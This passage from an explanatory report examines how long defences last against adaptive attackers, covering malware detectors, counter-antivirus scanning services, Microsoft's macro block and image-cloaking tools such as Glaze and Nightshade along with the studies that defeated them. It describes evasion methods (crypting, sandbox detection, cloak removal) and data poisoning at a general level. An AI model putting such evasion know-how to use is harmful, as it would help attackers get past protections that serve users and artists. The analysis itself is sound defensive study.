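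These tests all measure how well a detector's accuracy holds up as malware in general changes, not how well it resists someone trying to evade that particular detector. Such an attacker could succeed much sooner, so the curves are better read as an upper limit on how long a detector would resist a targeted attack than as an estimate.

### When malware became simpler

A falling score does not prove that malware authors are getting better at hiding. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the opposite happened. NPM is the public registry from which JavaScript developers download packages of code, and attackers publish malicious ones there. The team ran 11 detection tools, some in several variants, on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular harmless packages.

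SAP_DT, a decision tree that uses 140 statistical features of a package, caught 87.15% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39.49% of those from 2023. Meanwhile, the share of malicious packages using any of eight evasion techniques fell from 37.8% in the years up to 2020 to 22.1% in 2024–25. The use of encoding to disguise code fell from 19.3% to 2.3%. Malicious packages also made fewer calls to sensitive functions, with the average dropping from 12.52 in 2021 to 6.82 in 2023.

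Guo and colleagues attribute the failure to what SAP_DT learned from its training data, in which scrambled-looking text was a sign of malware. Later malware was mostly short, plain code that called standard functions, and it resembled an ordinary package on the features SAP_DT used. Guo and colleagues call this "concept convergence" and contrast it with concept drift. If concept drift means any change over time in what a detector must classify, convergence is a form of drift that does not require deliberate evasion. The registry did not scan packages before publication, so attackers had little reason to disguise malicious ones.

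ProfMal, a newer and more sophisticated detector that builds a graph of each package's behaviour, also fell, from 90.42% to 65.93% over the same two years. SAP_DT later recovered somewhat without an update, because more attackers had begun to abuse the scripts that run when a user installs a package, and one of the detector's features happened to respond to them.

The evidence about attackers' motives is weaker than the evidence about their code. Some attackers may have written plainer code because they knew that disguise attracts attention. The collection also contains only malware that somebody eventually caught, so it may be missing well-hidden packages, and the 37.8% figure comes from only 249 packages. Still, the detector failed on code that used less disguise, so counting every fall in accuracy as successful evasion would overstate how fast attackers deliberately defeat defences.

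Some tools kept a steady detection rate. Packj_static, which flags any package that uses certain sensitive functions, caught over 97% of malware in every period. But it also flagged 6,234 of the 7,288 harmless packages, which would make it useless to most developers. IntelGuard, which has a language model compare each package with descriptions of similar known malware, stayed above 91% from 2021 onwards and raised only 108 false alarms. Those descriptions come from more than 8,000 reports on past threats. If some of the reports cover packages in the test, the evaluation breaks TESSERACT's rule that training material must be older than test material, and IntelGuard's steady rate would be weaker evidence of how it will handle future malware.

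### Detectors based on behaviour

If a detector loses accuracy because malware changes in appearance, one remedy is to train it on what programs do. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) tried this with the BODMAS files, using reports of what each program did in a sandbox, a closed environment for running suspect software. Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote 13,998 detection rules from the reports on 4,307 malicious programs from the first month. The team kept the 8,648 rules that passed a set of checks, including that a rule raise no false alarms on 7,006 harmless programs from the same month.

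Trident combines these rules with a conventional detector that examines the file without running it, and with Gemini's own assessment of the sandbox report, then takes the majority verdict. Over the next 12 months, the conventional detector's F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91, while Trident's started and finished at 0.975.

Up to May 2020, the conventional detector missed less than 5% of malware from families in its training data, but by September it missed 15%. New families also became more common, rising from 3% of malware in the first test month to a peak of 23% in July. The much older detectors in the study by Yang and colleagues scored well in June 2020, but their scores also fell in August and September. An average yearly rate of decline would not show these sudden drops. Detectors trained up to two years apart got worse in the same months, which suggests that the arrival of unfamiliar malware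 mattered more than a detector's age.

The malware in the Trident study dates from 2019 and 2020, but Gemini's training data runs to January 2025, so it may include these programs or descriptions of them. Saul and colleagues checked this by repeating the rule-writing with malware first seen in 2026. The new rules caught 93.9% of 589 held-out malicious programs, close to the 94.2% for the rules alone on the older files, so memorised samples are unlikely to explain the high detection rate. But the training and test programs in this check all came from 2026, so it did not measure how the rules' accuracy changes over time. The team also could not obtain new harmless files to measure false alarms. Gemini's training data may also include general information about which techniques spread after 2019, which no developer in 2019 could have had.

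Most of the malware that the behavioural rules missed had very short sandbox reports, because the program had either crashed or detected the sandbox and stayed idle. Malware authors were using the idling trick against emulators decades earlier. Running a program in a sandbox can also take five minutes or more, so Saul and colleagues expect a practical system to use other methods for the easy cases.

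### What retraining recovers and what it costs

The usual remedy for concept drift is to retrain the detector regularly on recent samples, which someone has to label. Active learning reduces this work by selecting which samples to label, typically those whose classification is least certain. A developer can't update a model this way once its weights are on other people's machines.

Pendlebury and colleagues measured how monthly retraining affects Drebin's performance over two years, and Kan and colleagues did the same over four. The scores are AUT based on F1.

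| Share of new apps labelled each month | Labels over two years | AUT over two years | Labels over four years | AUT over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 1,993 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 10,052 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 50,355 | 0.76 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 201,490 | 0.79 |

Labelling 1% of new apps recovers about half as much performance as full retraining. After that, each extra label adds less, and in the two-year test labelling all the new apps was no better than labelling a quarter of them. Even full retraining left Drebin below its cross-validation scores of 0.91 and 0.85, because each month's new malware arrives before the detector has trained on it.

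Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 samples a day by hand. At that rate, the 709 labels take nine days of work spread over two years, while labelling all 71,988 apps would take 900 days, which is more than two years. The detector can also set aside apps it is unsure about, which raised Drebin's two-year AUT to 0.72 without any new labels. But somebody would have to examine the 10,283 apps it set aside.

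Better methods of choosing which samples to label have reduced the labelling work. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) introduced a method that needed 50 labels a month to reach an average F1 of 89% on one Android collection, compared with 400 for the best earlier method. At 80 labels a day, this cuts the work from five days a month to less than one. For Windows, Saul and colleagues retrained their conventional detector each month with labels for 1% of the previous month's files, which raised its average F1 over the year from 0.966 to 0.978. Trident scored slightly higher, at 0.982, without new labels, but it needed a sandbox report for every file.

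These experiments generally assume that correct labels are available as soon as the detector needs them. *ActDroid* (2024) shows that this assumption can make design choices look better than they would be with late labels. Research cited by Pendlebury and colleagues found that antivirus verdicts on a file take about a year to settle, so a detector retrained every month on such verdicts learns partly from labels that will later change.

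## Which features made some malware defences last longer?

Some malware defences failed almost at once, while others have held for years. A malware author can defeat a signature by changing one byte of a program and packing it again. By contrast, Microsoft's 2022 decision to block macros, small programs embedded in Office documents, all but ended a method of attack that had worked for almost three decades. Six features might account for such differences:

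- The defender can update the defence after release.
- Attackers cannot test against a copy in private.
- The defence keys on something the attack needs, not on its appearance.
- Each new attempt costs the attacker a lot.
- A failed attempt exposes the attacker.
- The defence closes a route altogether instead of judging what comes through it.

The evidence that these features made defences last longer is mostly historical. Outside a few laboratory studies, nobody has compared two versions of a defence that differed in only one feature, and a defence with one of these features often had others too. Many of the accounts also come from security companies and police forces describing their own successes.

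### A rule's life and a system's life

How durable antivirus software looks depends on whether one considers a single rule or the system that issues it. A rule is one fixed test for telling malicious files from harmless ones, such as a signature, a heuristic or a single trained version of a classifier. A system is the organisation that keeps issuing rules, with its analysts, its supply of new samples and its connection to customers' machines. A rule may be useless within days, but companies have been issuing new rules since the late 1980s.

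*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest between attackers and defenders as a cycle, using spam filters as an example. A spammer learns that a filter penalises the word "cheap" and writes "che4p" instead. The filter's designer collects the new messages and retrains the filter to penalise "che4p", and the spammer tries something else. Each version of the filter works for only a short time, but the cycle can continue indefinitely.

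Direct measurements of a single signature's useful life are hard to find, and an average would not mean much. A signature keeps matching the file it came from, but it loses its value when the malware's author switches to a version it doesn't match. That may happen on the day the vendor issues the signature, or never. Cascade was still infecting computers in 1995, about eight years after it first appeared, so a signature for it had a long useful life. At the other extreme, Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025 (cited by Saul and colleagues). No vendor could have analysts study each of those files, so vendors' systems have to keep producing rules that each cover many files.

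Of the six features, the ability to update has the best evidence, because researchers have run the same detector with and without it. Over two years, the detector Drebin scored 0.58 without retraining and as much as 0.82 with monthly retraining. However, nobody in that experiment was targeting Drebin and adapting to each new version.

Updates also help only people who install them. IBM's X-Force team (2024) found that the exploit it saw most often in spam documents in 2023 used a flaw in Office's equation editor. Microsoft had released a fix in November 2017, so attackers were still targeting unpatched copies about six years later.

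Anyone forecasting from the malware record therefore has to choose between two very different numbers. The life of a rule is the closer match for a defence inside published weights, because the developer cannot replace the copies people already have.

### Testing in private

Malware authors who can test a program against scanners before releasing it don't have to guess whether the scanners will catch it. VirusTotal offers such a test, but Heise's *Operation Endgame* points out that it stores every file, so a malware author who uses it hands over a sample. Counter-antivirus services also ran a customer's file through many commercial scanners, but promised not to share it.

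For years the largest known service of this kind was Scan4You. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* reports that Ruslans Bondars, who lived in Riga, ran the service from at least 2009 until 2016, and that it had thousands of users. One customer used it to test malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from shops across the United States, costing one retailer about $292 million. The developer of Citadel, a malware toolkit that criminals used to infect over 11 million computers, built Scan4You testing into the toolkit. A federal court sentenced Bondars in September 2018 and put the total losses at $20.5 billion.

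AVCheck sold the same kind of check until 27 May 2025, when American, Dutch and Finnish authorities took it offline. They also seized a site that sold crypting, which disguises malware so that scanners don't recognise it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, investigators made undercover purchases to confirm what the sites were for, and found links between the services and known ransomware groups. *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains that customers disguised a program with one kind of service, tested it with the other, and deployed it only after the test showed that scanners would miss it.

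Many criminals paid for private testing, which is good evidence that it was useful to them, but this doesn't show how much longer a scanner would last without it. The closest thing to an experiment came in May 2017, when Scan4You went offline after the arrest of Bondars and a second suspect. Trend Micro, a security company that had been helping the FBI, describes what followed in *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted*. It had expected many of Scan4You's customers to move to VirusCheckMate, the only major rival still online, but it saw no significant growth there and concluded that most of Scan4You's users had stopped using public services of this type.

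This result is weaker than it looks. Trend Micro could see when the services looked up web addresses, but not when they scanned files, so it would have missed customers who moved to VirusCheckMate only to scan files. Other customers may have installed several scanners on their own machines. The data also don't show whether antivirus products caught more malware after the closure, which is what matters for durability. The business also recovered. When the police closed AVCheck eight years later, the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* described it as one of the largest services of its kind in the world.

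### When a test gives the attacker away

The Scan4You case also contains the best example of a test that exposed the attacker. The operators had stopped information about file scans from reaching Trend Micro, but overlooked web address lookups. Malware authors usually ran these just before a campaign, to check that the servers they planned to use did not already have a bad reputation. From 2012, Trend Micro could see these lookups, and in many cases it blocked the new addresses before the attackers could use them, which left those attackers worse off than if they had not tested.

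Trend Micro doesn't say how many campaigns it stopped this way, and it had an obvious interest in telling the story. Attackers also seem willing to accept some exposure. Saul and colleagues cite research showing that malware developers often test early versions on VirusTotal, even though legitimate services like it share information about uploads with antivirus companies. A developer who can easily produce another version loses little when a vendor sees the current one.

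Exposure matters more when it leads to an arrest, but arrests are slow. Bondars ran Scan4You for at least seven years, and Trend Micro had studied it for about five years when it closed. In the AVCheck case, the Dutch police collected evidence on users and administrators and put up a fake login page to warn customers. The suspected operator had left for the United Arab Emirates around the time of the seizure, according to SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands*. The police arrested him at Schiphol airport in January 2026, more than seven months later. Takedowns may also need repeating. Netherlands Police's *Operation Endgame* reports that investigators had to take down Amadey and StealC, two programs used to steal login details, a second time.

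The evidence that exposure makes a defence last longer is weak. It consists of an unknown number of successes by one company and a few prosecutions whose effect on other attackers nobody has measured.

### Keying on what the attack needs

Emulation, the older example, relied on polymorphic viruses having to unscramble themselves. It lasted about five years before attackers had a general way around it, compared with about two years or less for earlier defences, although the move from DOS to Windows probably inflates the five-year figure.

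The Trident experiment is a cleaner comparison because Saul and colleagues ran their behavioural rules and a conventional detector on the same files. On malware from familiar families, the conventional detector's miss rate reached 15% by the end of the year. The behavioural rules, with a language model settling the unclear cases, missed 3% to 7% every month.

The results varied more for malware families absent from the training data. In the first test month, the rules missed 24% of this malware, while the conventional detector missed 50%. From February to August 2020, the two were within five percentage points of each other, and in May the conventional detector was slightly ahead. The rules led by ten points again in September.

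One of the unfamiliar families, Fynloski, first appeared in January 2020, four months after training ended. The conventional detector gave one Fynloski file a score of 0.36, on a scale from 0 for harmless to 1 for malicious, and let it through. The rules caught this file because it did several things that three older families had also done. According to Saul and colleagues, a malware writer can change a file's size or byte pattern by accident during a routine update, but finding a new way for malware to survive a restart takes substantial work.

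But looking at behaviour was not enough to make a defence last. Saul and colleagues also trained three ordinary machine-learning detectors on the same behaviour reports, and these lost accuracy in the second half of the year while the rules held steady. They suggest this happened because such detectors learn accidental patterns. In one collection that other researchers examined, the word "Spotify" appeared in 3% of the behaviour reports, all of them for malware. A detector trained on that collection could learn to treat the word as a sign of malware, even though the malware didn't need it.

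This feature is also limited because harmless software often needs the same things as malware, as the false alarms from the NPM tool Packj_static showed. Another limit is that an attacker may be able to hide the necessary step from whoever is watching. IBM saw attackers in 2023 split their attacks into more and more stages, which gave them several chances to check for a sandbox or a security researcher before doing anything harmful.

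The evidence for this feature is moderate. The Trident comparison is a proper test, but it covers one collection and one year, and nobody in it was specifically trying to defeat the behavioural rules.

### The cost of another attempt

Cost may have helped defenders against image spam. In 2006, spammers began sending their text as pictures so that filters could not read it. Biggio and colleagues recount that filter designers responded with software that recognises letters in pictures, and with signatures for known spam images. Spammers defeated both methods by adding random noise to each picture. Researchers then trained classifiers that could accurately separate spam from ordinary photographs by their visual features.

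Image spam later declined, perhaps partly because of the classifiers. But pictures also took longer to produce than text and used more bandwidth, so a spammer could send fewer of them. To get past the classifiers, spammers would probably have needed more colourful and detailed pictures, which would have made the files even larger. Biggio and colleagues call the cause of the decline debatable, so this case supports only a weak conclusion.

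They also recommend that designers simulate likely attacks and fix the weaknesses this reveals before release. They expect this to slow the cycle, because the attacker needs more time, skill and resources to find the next weakness. They concede that it cannot prepare a defence for what the designer doesn't know about the attacker.

Another attempt to evade detection seems to be cheap for makers of ordinary malware. IBM found common packers and similar tools for disguising malware in more than 60% of the malicious executable files it saw in email in 2023. Prices would be better evidence, but in its accounts of Scan4You and AVCheck, the Justice Department reports that customers paid, not how much.

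A defence that takes a lot of work to beat may still not last long if only the first attacker has to do that work. Proofpoint, a company that scans billions of emails a day, says in *Crime Finds a Way* that when one criminal group adopts a new technique, others are using it within weeks or months. Some groups can also do a lot of trial and error. CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros* (2023) reports that the group TA570, which had relied almost entirely on macros, later tried as many as six different attack chains in a single month. The bandwidth needed for image spam was a different kind of obstacle, because every spammer needed it again for every message.

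### Closing a route: the macro block

Office macros automate routine work, such as filling in a spreadsheet from other files. Criminals used them to install malware by emailing people a document containing a malicious macro and persuading them to click a button marked "Enable content". According to FutureCIO's summary of research by Proofpoint, this method remained popular for almost three decades.

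Microsoft closed the route in two steps. In October 2021 it announced that it would block XL4 macros, an old type specific to Excel. *Helping users stay safe*, by a Microsoft employee posting as Kellie_msft (2022), announced on 7 February 2022 that Office would also block the more widely used VBA macros in files from the internet. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, Windows labels files that arrive from the internet. When a user opens a labelled document containing macros, Office shows a warning that no longer has a button to enable them. Office does not try to work out whether the macro is malicious, so disguising it doesn't help the attacker.

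Macros still run despite the block if the file is in a folder that the user or employer has marked as trusted, if the user had already enabled them before the change, or if they carry a digital signature from a publisher the user trusts. Once the user trusts a publisher, Office accepts every macro validly signed with the same certificate. The block does not apply to Office on Macs. A user can also unblock a file by changing its properties, although that takes more effort than clicking a button.

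Attackers' use of macros fell steeply. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Proofpoint counted almost 700 campaigns using VBA macros in 2021 and nearly as many using XL4 macros. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) found that the use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. By early 2023, macros hardly appeared in Proofpoint's data. IBM recorded a 93% fall in spam carrying documents with VBA macros in 2023, and saw almost no such spam after late March.

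Proofpoint's 66% fall came before the VBA block started reaching Office's main update channel on 27 July 2022. Preview users had received the block in April, but some business customers did not get it until January 2023. The fall must therefore have had another cause, such as the XL4 block or criminals preparing for a change they knew was coming. Proofpoint favours the second explanation. It also warns that a single large group can move its figures, as probably happened in March 2022, when the group behind the Emotet malware sent a burst of XL4 documents. Still, both companies recorded a near-disappearance once the VBA block was fully in force, and it is hard to think of another cause that fits as well.

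### Where the attackers went

Attackers who had relied on macros switched to other methods. Between October 2021 and June 2022, Proofpoint saw the number of campaigns using container files (which hold other files inside them) or Windows shortcuts rise by nearly 175%. NCSC Ireland (2022), the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, reported the same shift in June 2022 and said the macro changes had forced it. Over the next four years, attackers went through a series of substitutes.

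| Route | When attackers favoured it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Disk images | 2022 | Fell after a Microsoft update in November 2022; rare by 2023 |
| Windows shortcut files | Peaks in June and September 2022 | Declined, for no clear reason |
| Malware hidden in web-page attachments | Mid-2022 to early 2023 | Down 96% in 2023, probably because of better detection |
| OneNote attachments | January to March 2023 | Nearly vanished around the time Microsoft blocked risky embedded files in April |
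| Links and PDF files | From December 2022 | Still common in 2026 |
| ClickFix | From November 2024 | Still common in 2026 |

Substitutes seem to have lasted longer when they had more legitimate uses. Few people email disk images for legitimate reasons, so a filter can treat nearly all of them as suspicious. But people routinely email links and PDFs, and IBM judges that no organisation could feasibly block them all. Defenders therefore have to judge each one individually, which puts them back in the contest with attackers that signature scanners have always faced.

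Macros were hard to block because many businesses depend on them. Microsoft advised organisations to find out which departments used macros before the block arrived. Even so, Sophos' *That didn't last* reports that Microsoft withdrew the block in July 2022 after feedback from users, promising that the withdrawal was temporary. It resumed the rollout on 20 July. The disruption to legitimate users may help explain why a simple and effective measure took almost three decades to arrive.

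ClickFix avoids the need for a malicious attachment. The attacker shows a fake error message or job application form and tricks the user into copying a command and running it. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) attributed 47% of the attacks in alerts from its Defender Experts team to ClickFix and 35% to conventional phishing. The 2026 edition still lists ClickFix among the main ways attackers gain access. Attackers have also found another use for Office documents. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) found that Word files carried 40% of phishing attacks that used QR codes in June 2026. Those documents don't need a macro, since the victim scans the code with a phone.

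The macro block is strong evidence that closing a route can end its use, but much weaker evidence that doing so reduces overall harm. Proofpoint counted campaigns and IBM counted emails, and neither figure measures how many people the attackers infected before and after the block. Criminals presumably preferred macros because they worked better than the alternatives, so losing them should have made their attacks less effective, but these figures do not measure by how much.

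The case also shows that a defence can last even when attackers can test against it privately. Anyone could install Office and try documents against the block as often as they liked without Microsoft knowing. Such testing is most useful when a small change to the malware can get it past the defence, but the block stops every macro from the internet unless one of the exceptions applies.

But the block depended on later updates. Attackers had started using disk images partly because the files inside them did not carry the internet label, so the block did not apply to those files. Microsoft's November 2022 update partly fixed this, and CyberScoop reports that leading criminal groups then used disk images much less. If Microsoft had been unable to change its software after release, this way around the block would have kept working.

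## How long has data cloaking protected images?

The best-known tools for cloaking images mostly lasted between five and twenty months before researchers published a way to defeat them, and some could be beaten on the day they came out. Microsoft could repair its macro block when attackers found a way around it, but an artist can't update the cloak on a picture that a stranger has already downloaded. The original cloak therefore has to withstand attacks developed later.

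### How a cloak works

An image model turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, that sums up what the model has found in it. Pictures that look alike to the model get similar vectors. A cloak is a change to the pixels that people hardly notice but that moves the vector a long way. To protect photos of faces, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, calculate the change by solving this problem:

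minimise over *δ*: Dist(Φ(*t*), Φ(*x* + *δ*)), subject to |*δ*| < *ρ*

Here *x* is the user's photo, *δ* is the cloak, and *t* is a photo of another person, used as a decoy. Φ is the part of the model that produces feature vectors, and Dist measures how far apart two vectors are. |*δ*| is how visible the cloak is, and *ρ* is the most visibility the user will accept. The program looks for the change that brings the photo's vector closest to the decoy's while remaining too faint to notice. The team's original goal was to move the photo's vector as far as possible from its starting point. They added the decoy because it speeds up the search and avoids extreme vectors that would look suspicious.

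As a much simplified example, suppose a vector has only two numbers. Alice's ordinary photos sit at (0, 0), the decoy is at (10, 0), and her cloaked photos end up at (7, 0). A company collects the cloaked photos and labels them "Alice". Later, a street camera takes a new, uncloaked photo of her, which the model places at (0, 0). The company's system then looks for the nearest labelled photo. Alice's cloaked photos are 7 units away, but a photo of Bob at (2, 2) is only about 2.8 units away, so the system identifies her as Bob.

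*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), which protects artists' styles, uses nearly the same formula but replaces the decoy *t* with Ω(*x*, *T*), a copy of the artist's picture that a program has redrawn in a different style *T*. Because the two pictures have the same content, the cloak changes mainly what the model records about style. The Glaze website gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that a model might register as an abstract painting. Someone who fine-tunes a model on cloaked pictures should get images in the wrong style.

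### Faces, styles and training data

A University of Chicago team released Fawkes, a photo-cloaking tool, in July 2020. In the team's tests, models trained on cloaked photos failed to recognise the person at least 95% of the time, and commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ failed every time. Protection stayed above 80% when half of the collected photos were uncloaked, if the user also posted pictures under a second identity. *LowKey* (January 2021) introduced a similar tool and found it highly effective against commercial services, but warned that a specially engineered system might get around it.

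In the same month, *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) proposed a method that needs no decoy. It adds faint noise to a picture so that a model makes almost no error on it. Because training adjusts a model to reduce its errors, the model then learns very little from the picture. The method worked in a face recognition case study, although the paper acknowledges many practical obstacles to using it at scale. A rival method in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) cut a model's accuracy on protected people to 8%, half its accuracy with unlearnable examples. According to *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025), researchers have since tried to protect music, text, network data and medical images in similar ways.

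Glaze came out in March 2023, from the same Chicago laboratory as Fawkes. About 93% of the artists who judged imitations of glazed work rated the protection successful, and more than 85% still did after the team tried several countermeasures against the cloak. The success rate was 87.2% when only a quarter of an artist's online work was cloaked. Strengthening the cloak by raising its visibility limit from 0.05 to 0.2 increased the success rate only from 93.3% to 96.1%, but reduced the share of artists willing to post the result from over 92% to about a third.

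Nightshade, also from Chicago, is meant to damage models rather than hide one artist's style. Training on its pictures makes a model connect a prompt with the wrong concept. *Nightshade* (October 2023) showed that this was feasible and suggested that it might encourage model developers to license their training data. Nightshade could therefore succeed without being unbeatable, if it made scraping pictures more trouble than paying for them.

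### A fixed picture and a model chosen later

The main argument against all these tools comes from *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, June 2021). A user cloaks a picture once, but the person training a model can choose that model years later. The cloak therefore has to fool every future model, each of which only has to cope with cloaks that already exist.

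In the example above, a newer model might place Alice's cloaked photos at (1, 0) instead of (7, 0). A new photo of her would then be closest to her own pictures, so the system would identify her correctly. She could switch to a better tool, but the company could ignore her new pictures and keep using the old ones. Faces change slowly enough that a model trained on photos of someone at 20 can recognise the same person at 30. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race. Unlike a spam filter's designer, who can answer each new trick, Alice cannot change the copies the company already has.

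They tested this with more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities, cloaking one person's photos at a time and averaging the results over 20 people. An older recognition model misidentified cloaked people in 55–77% of new photos, compared with 8% for people without cloaks, so the tools worked against that model. A model adapted to the tools recognised cloaked people as reliably as uncloaked people. The team also trained a detector that found cloaked photos with 99.8% precision and recall. Being detected is itself a privacy risk, because the police might take an interest in people who try to avoid recognition.

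A company that knew nothing about the tools could defeat them by waiting for better models. The original Fawkes substantially raised the error rate of only one model, the one its designers had targeted. Version 1.0, a major update released in April 2021, completely fooled the model it targeted and worked against several others, but it failed against MagFace, a model published the month before. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a version of OpenAI's image model CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. They knew of no recognition system built on CLIP, so this result shows only what a company could have done.

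Changing tools did not help people who had already posted pictures. The new cloak could fool one model every time, but when half of someone's photos had the original Fawkes cloak and half had the new one, that model's error rate was only 6%. Even one uncloaked photo could greatly weaken the protection, and most people had uncloaked photos online before Fawkes existed. In the two-number example, a single uncloaked photo of Alice at (0, 0) would be the nearest match for any new photo of her.

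The photo collections were tidier than those a company would scrape from the web, which may have made recognition easier. But the tests counted only a model's first guess, while the police could work through a list of 50 candidates. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that people who want protection from face recognition need legislation.

### Tests of the artists' tools

Spawning, a company that runs a rival scheme for opting out of AI training, was the first to claim it had beaten Glaze. Its undated post *We tested Glaze art cloaking*, which describes the tool as newly available, reports that this took less than an hour. But Spawning tested only pictures by Salvador Dalí and judged the results by eye. It thought even the model trained on glazed pictures had captured his style, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection there was to remove.

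An academic removal method called IMPRESS followed in late 2023. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the method in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* and reported several weaknesses, including a limited effect for artists who were not already famous. But Ben Zhao, one of the laboratory's leaders, told Scientific American that at least one academic attempt had partly compromised Glaze.

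*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, June 2024) provided better evidence. It tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of ten artists. Human raters compared imitations based on protected art with imitations based on unprotected art. If a tool gave no protection, raters would prefer each kind about half the time. With the most effective workaround, they preferred the imitation based on protected art in over 40% of comparisons for the median artist, whichever tool was used. The rate was about the same for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), which answers part of the Chicago team's objection to IMPRESS.

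Glaze also did worse than expected when nobody tried to get around it. Raters preferred the imitation based on glazed art 30% of the time, whereas Glaze's original results implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the gap to small differences in how the two teams fine-tuned their models, which artists can't control.

The raters were online workers, because most of the artists the team approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Protection also varied greatly between artists, and the tools did not let them check how well their own work was protected. The most important finding for durability is that the successful methods used only software that already existed when the tools came out. A capable imitator could have beaten the tools from the start, so the 15 months between Glaze's release and this study measure how long it took someone to publish a thorough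 test.

Nightshade was first publicly defeated a year later, in June 2025, when the University of Cambridge announced a study by its researchers and colleagues in Darmstadt and San Antonio. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi et al., 2025) reports detecting 99.98% of Nightshade images without wrongly flagging any clean ones, and effectively removing the protection. The method also worked on Glaze. Detection alone might not harm artists, since a developer who discards every protected image is doing roughly what the artist wanted. Removal is worse for artists because the developer can then train on the image. The LightShed project shares its code only on request and only for research.

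By 2026, defeating a cloak no longer required a purpose-built method. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports eight case studies on a range of protections, including Mist and a tool against face manipulation. Ordinary image-generation models defeated all the protections without being adapted to any of them. In the four case studies that also tested specialised removal methods, the ordinary models did better. The researchers tried to redesign two of the protections to resist these models, but both attempts failed.

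Larger and more advanced image models were better at removing the protections. Companies will keep improving such models for other reasons, so the resources needed to remove a cloak can fall even if nobody is working on better removal methods.

| Protection | Release | What its makers measured | First public defeat | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes | July 2020 | At least 95% protection | June 2021 | 11 |
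| LowKey | January 2021 | Highly effective against commercial services | June 2021 | 5 |
| Unlearnable examples | January 2021 | Success in tests that included face recognition | May 2023 at the latest | 28 at most |
| Glaze | March 2023 | About 93% of artists' ratings | June 2024, with disputed claims in 2023 | 15 |
| Nightshade | October 2023 (paper) | Feasibility, not a protection rate | June 2025 | 20 |

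Unlearnable examples are counted as defeated in 2023, when *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* reported making such data learnable again. Hönig and colleagues trace the underlying weakness to research from 2021, so the real interval may be much shorter. Nightshade's interval is measured from its paper and would be shorter if measured from the tool's later release. Glaze lasted about nine months if IMPRESS counts as a defeat.

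Researchers continue to propose new cloaks. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) reports protecting faces about 87% of the time, averaged over six recognition models, although common edits to the picture weaken the cloak by an amount that depends on the model. *FeatMark* (2026) instead uses a cloak to carry a hidden mark that should reappear in the output of any model fine-tuned on the picture, so that the artist can prove the copying afterwards. This would be useful even if the cloak didn't prevent copying, but the mark also has to survive attempts to remove it. The protections that Pleimling and colleagues defeated include SIREN, which had a similar purpose and was published only in 2025.

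### Is temporary protection worth having?

The Chicago team told artists from the start that a future attack might defeat Glaze. It responded to the 2024 study by releasing version 2.1, which better resisted the study's methods. In a reply on the Glaze website, the team says that those methods often damage the picture, especially faces and textured art. It also rejects the idea that imperfect protection is worse than none, pointing out that antivirus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are valuable even though none is future-proof.

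The comparison with antivirus scanners is only partly right, because vendors can update scanners already in use. A new version of Glaze protects the pictures an artist cloaks from then on, but not the copies other people saved earlier. Glaze is in a better position than Fawkes, though, because styles change faster than faces. More than 81% of the artists in the team's survey said their style had changed over their career. Among those with work already online, over 40% expected the amount to grow by more than a quarter within a year. An imitator who wants an artist's latest style needs recent pictures, and those can have the latest cloak.

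Hönig and colleagues worry that a weak tool may persuade artists to post work they would otherwise have kept offline. This is a real possibility, since 53% of the surveyed artists who posted work online expected to remove some of it or post less. But 55% of that group thought that doing so would significantly harm their careers. An artist who has to post anyway loses only some time and a little image quality by using a weak cloak, but one who would otherwise have kept the work private could be worse off trusting it than having no cloak.

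The team also argues that a cloak can make imitation take more work. Without one, fine-tuning a model to copy an artist's style took less than 20 minutes on a low-end consumer graphics card. The team kept Glaze's code private to make attacks on it harder to design. Having to get past a cloak might put off a casual imitator, but the results from Pleimling and colleagues suggest that doing so has become much easier since Glaze came out.

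The remaining argument for cloaks is that they could protect artists until laws and regulations catch up, which is the hope expressed on the Glaze website. Copyright may not be enough, because it covers particular works and not an artist's style. Art websites could also set consent rules. In November 2022, artists flooded the portfolio site ArtStation with protest images because it allowed AI-generated art. *ArtStation Has New Owners* (Plunkett, 2026) reports that the new owners are making protection against AI training the default. Such a rule may influence companies that want to stay on good terms with artists, but it is unlikely to stop a hobbyist from saving twenty pictures by hand.

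### How many people use cloaks, and who removes them?

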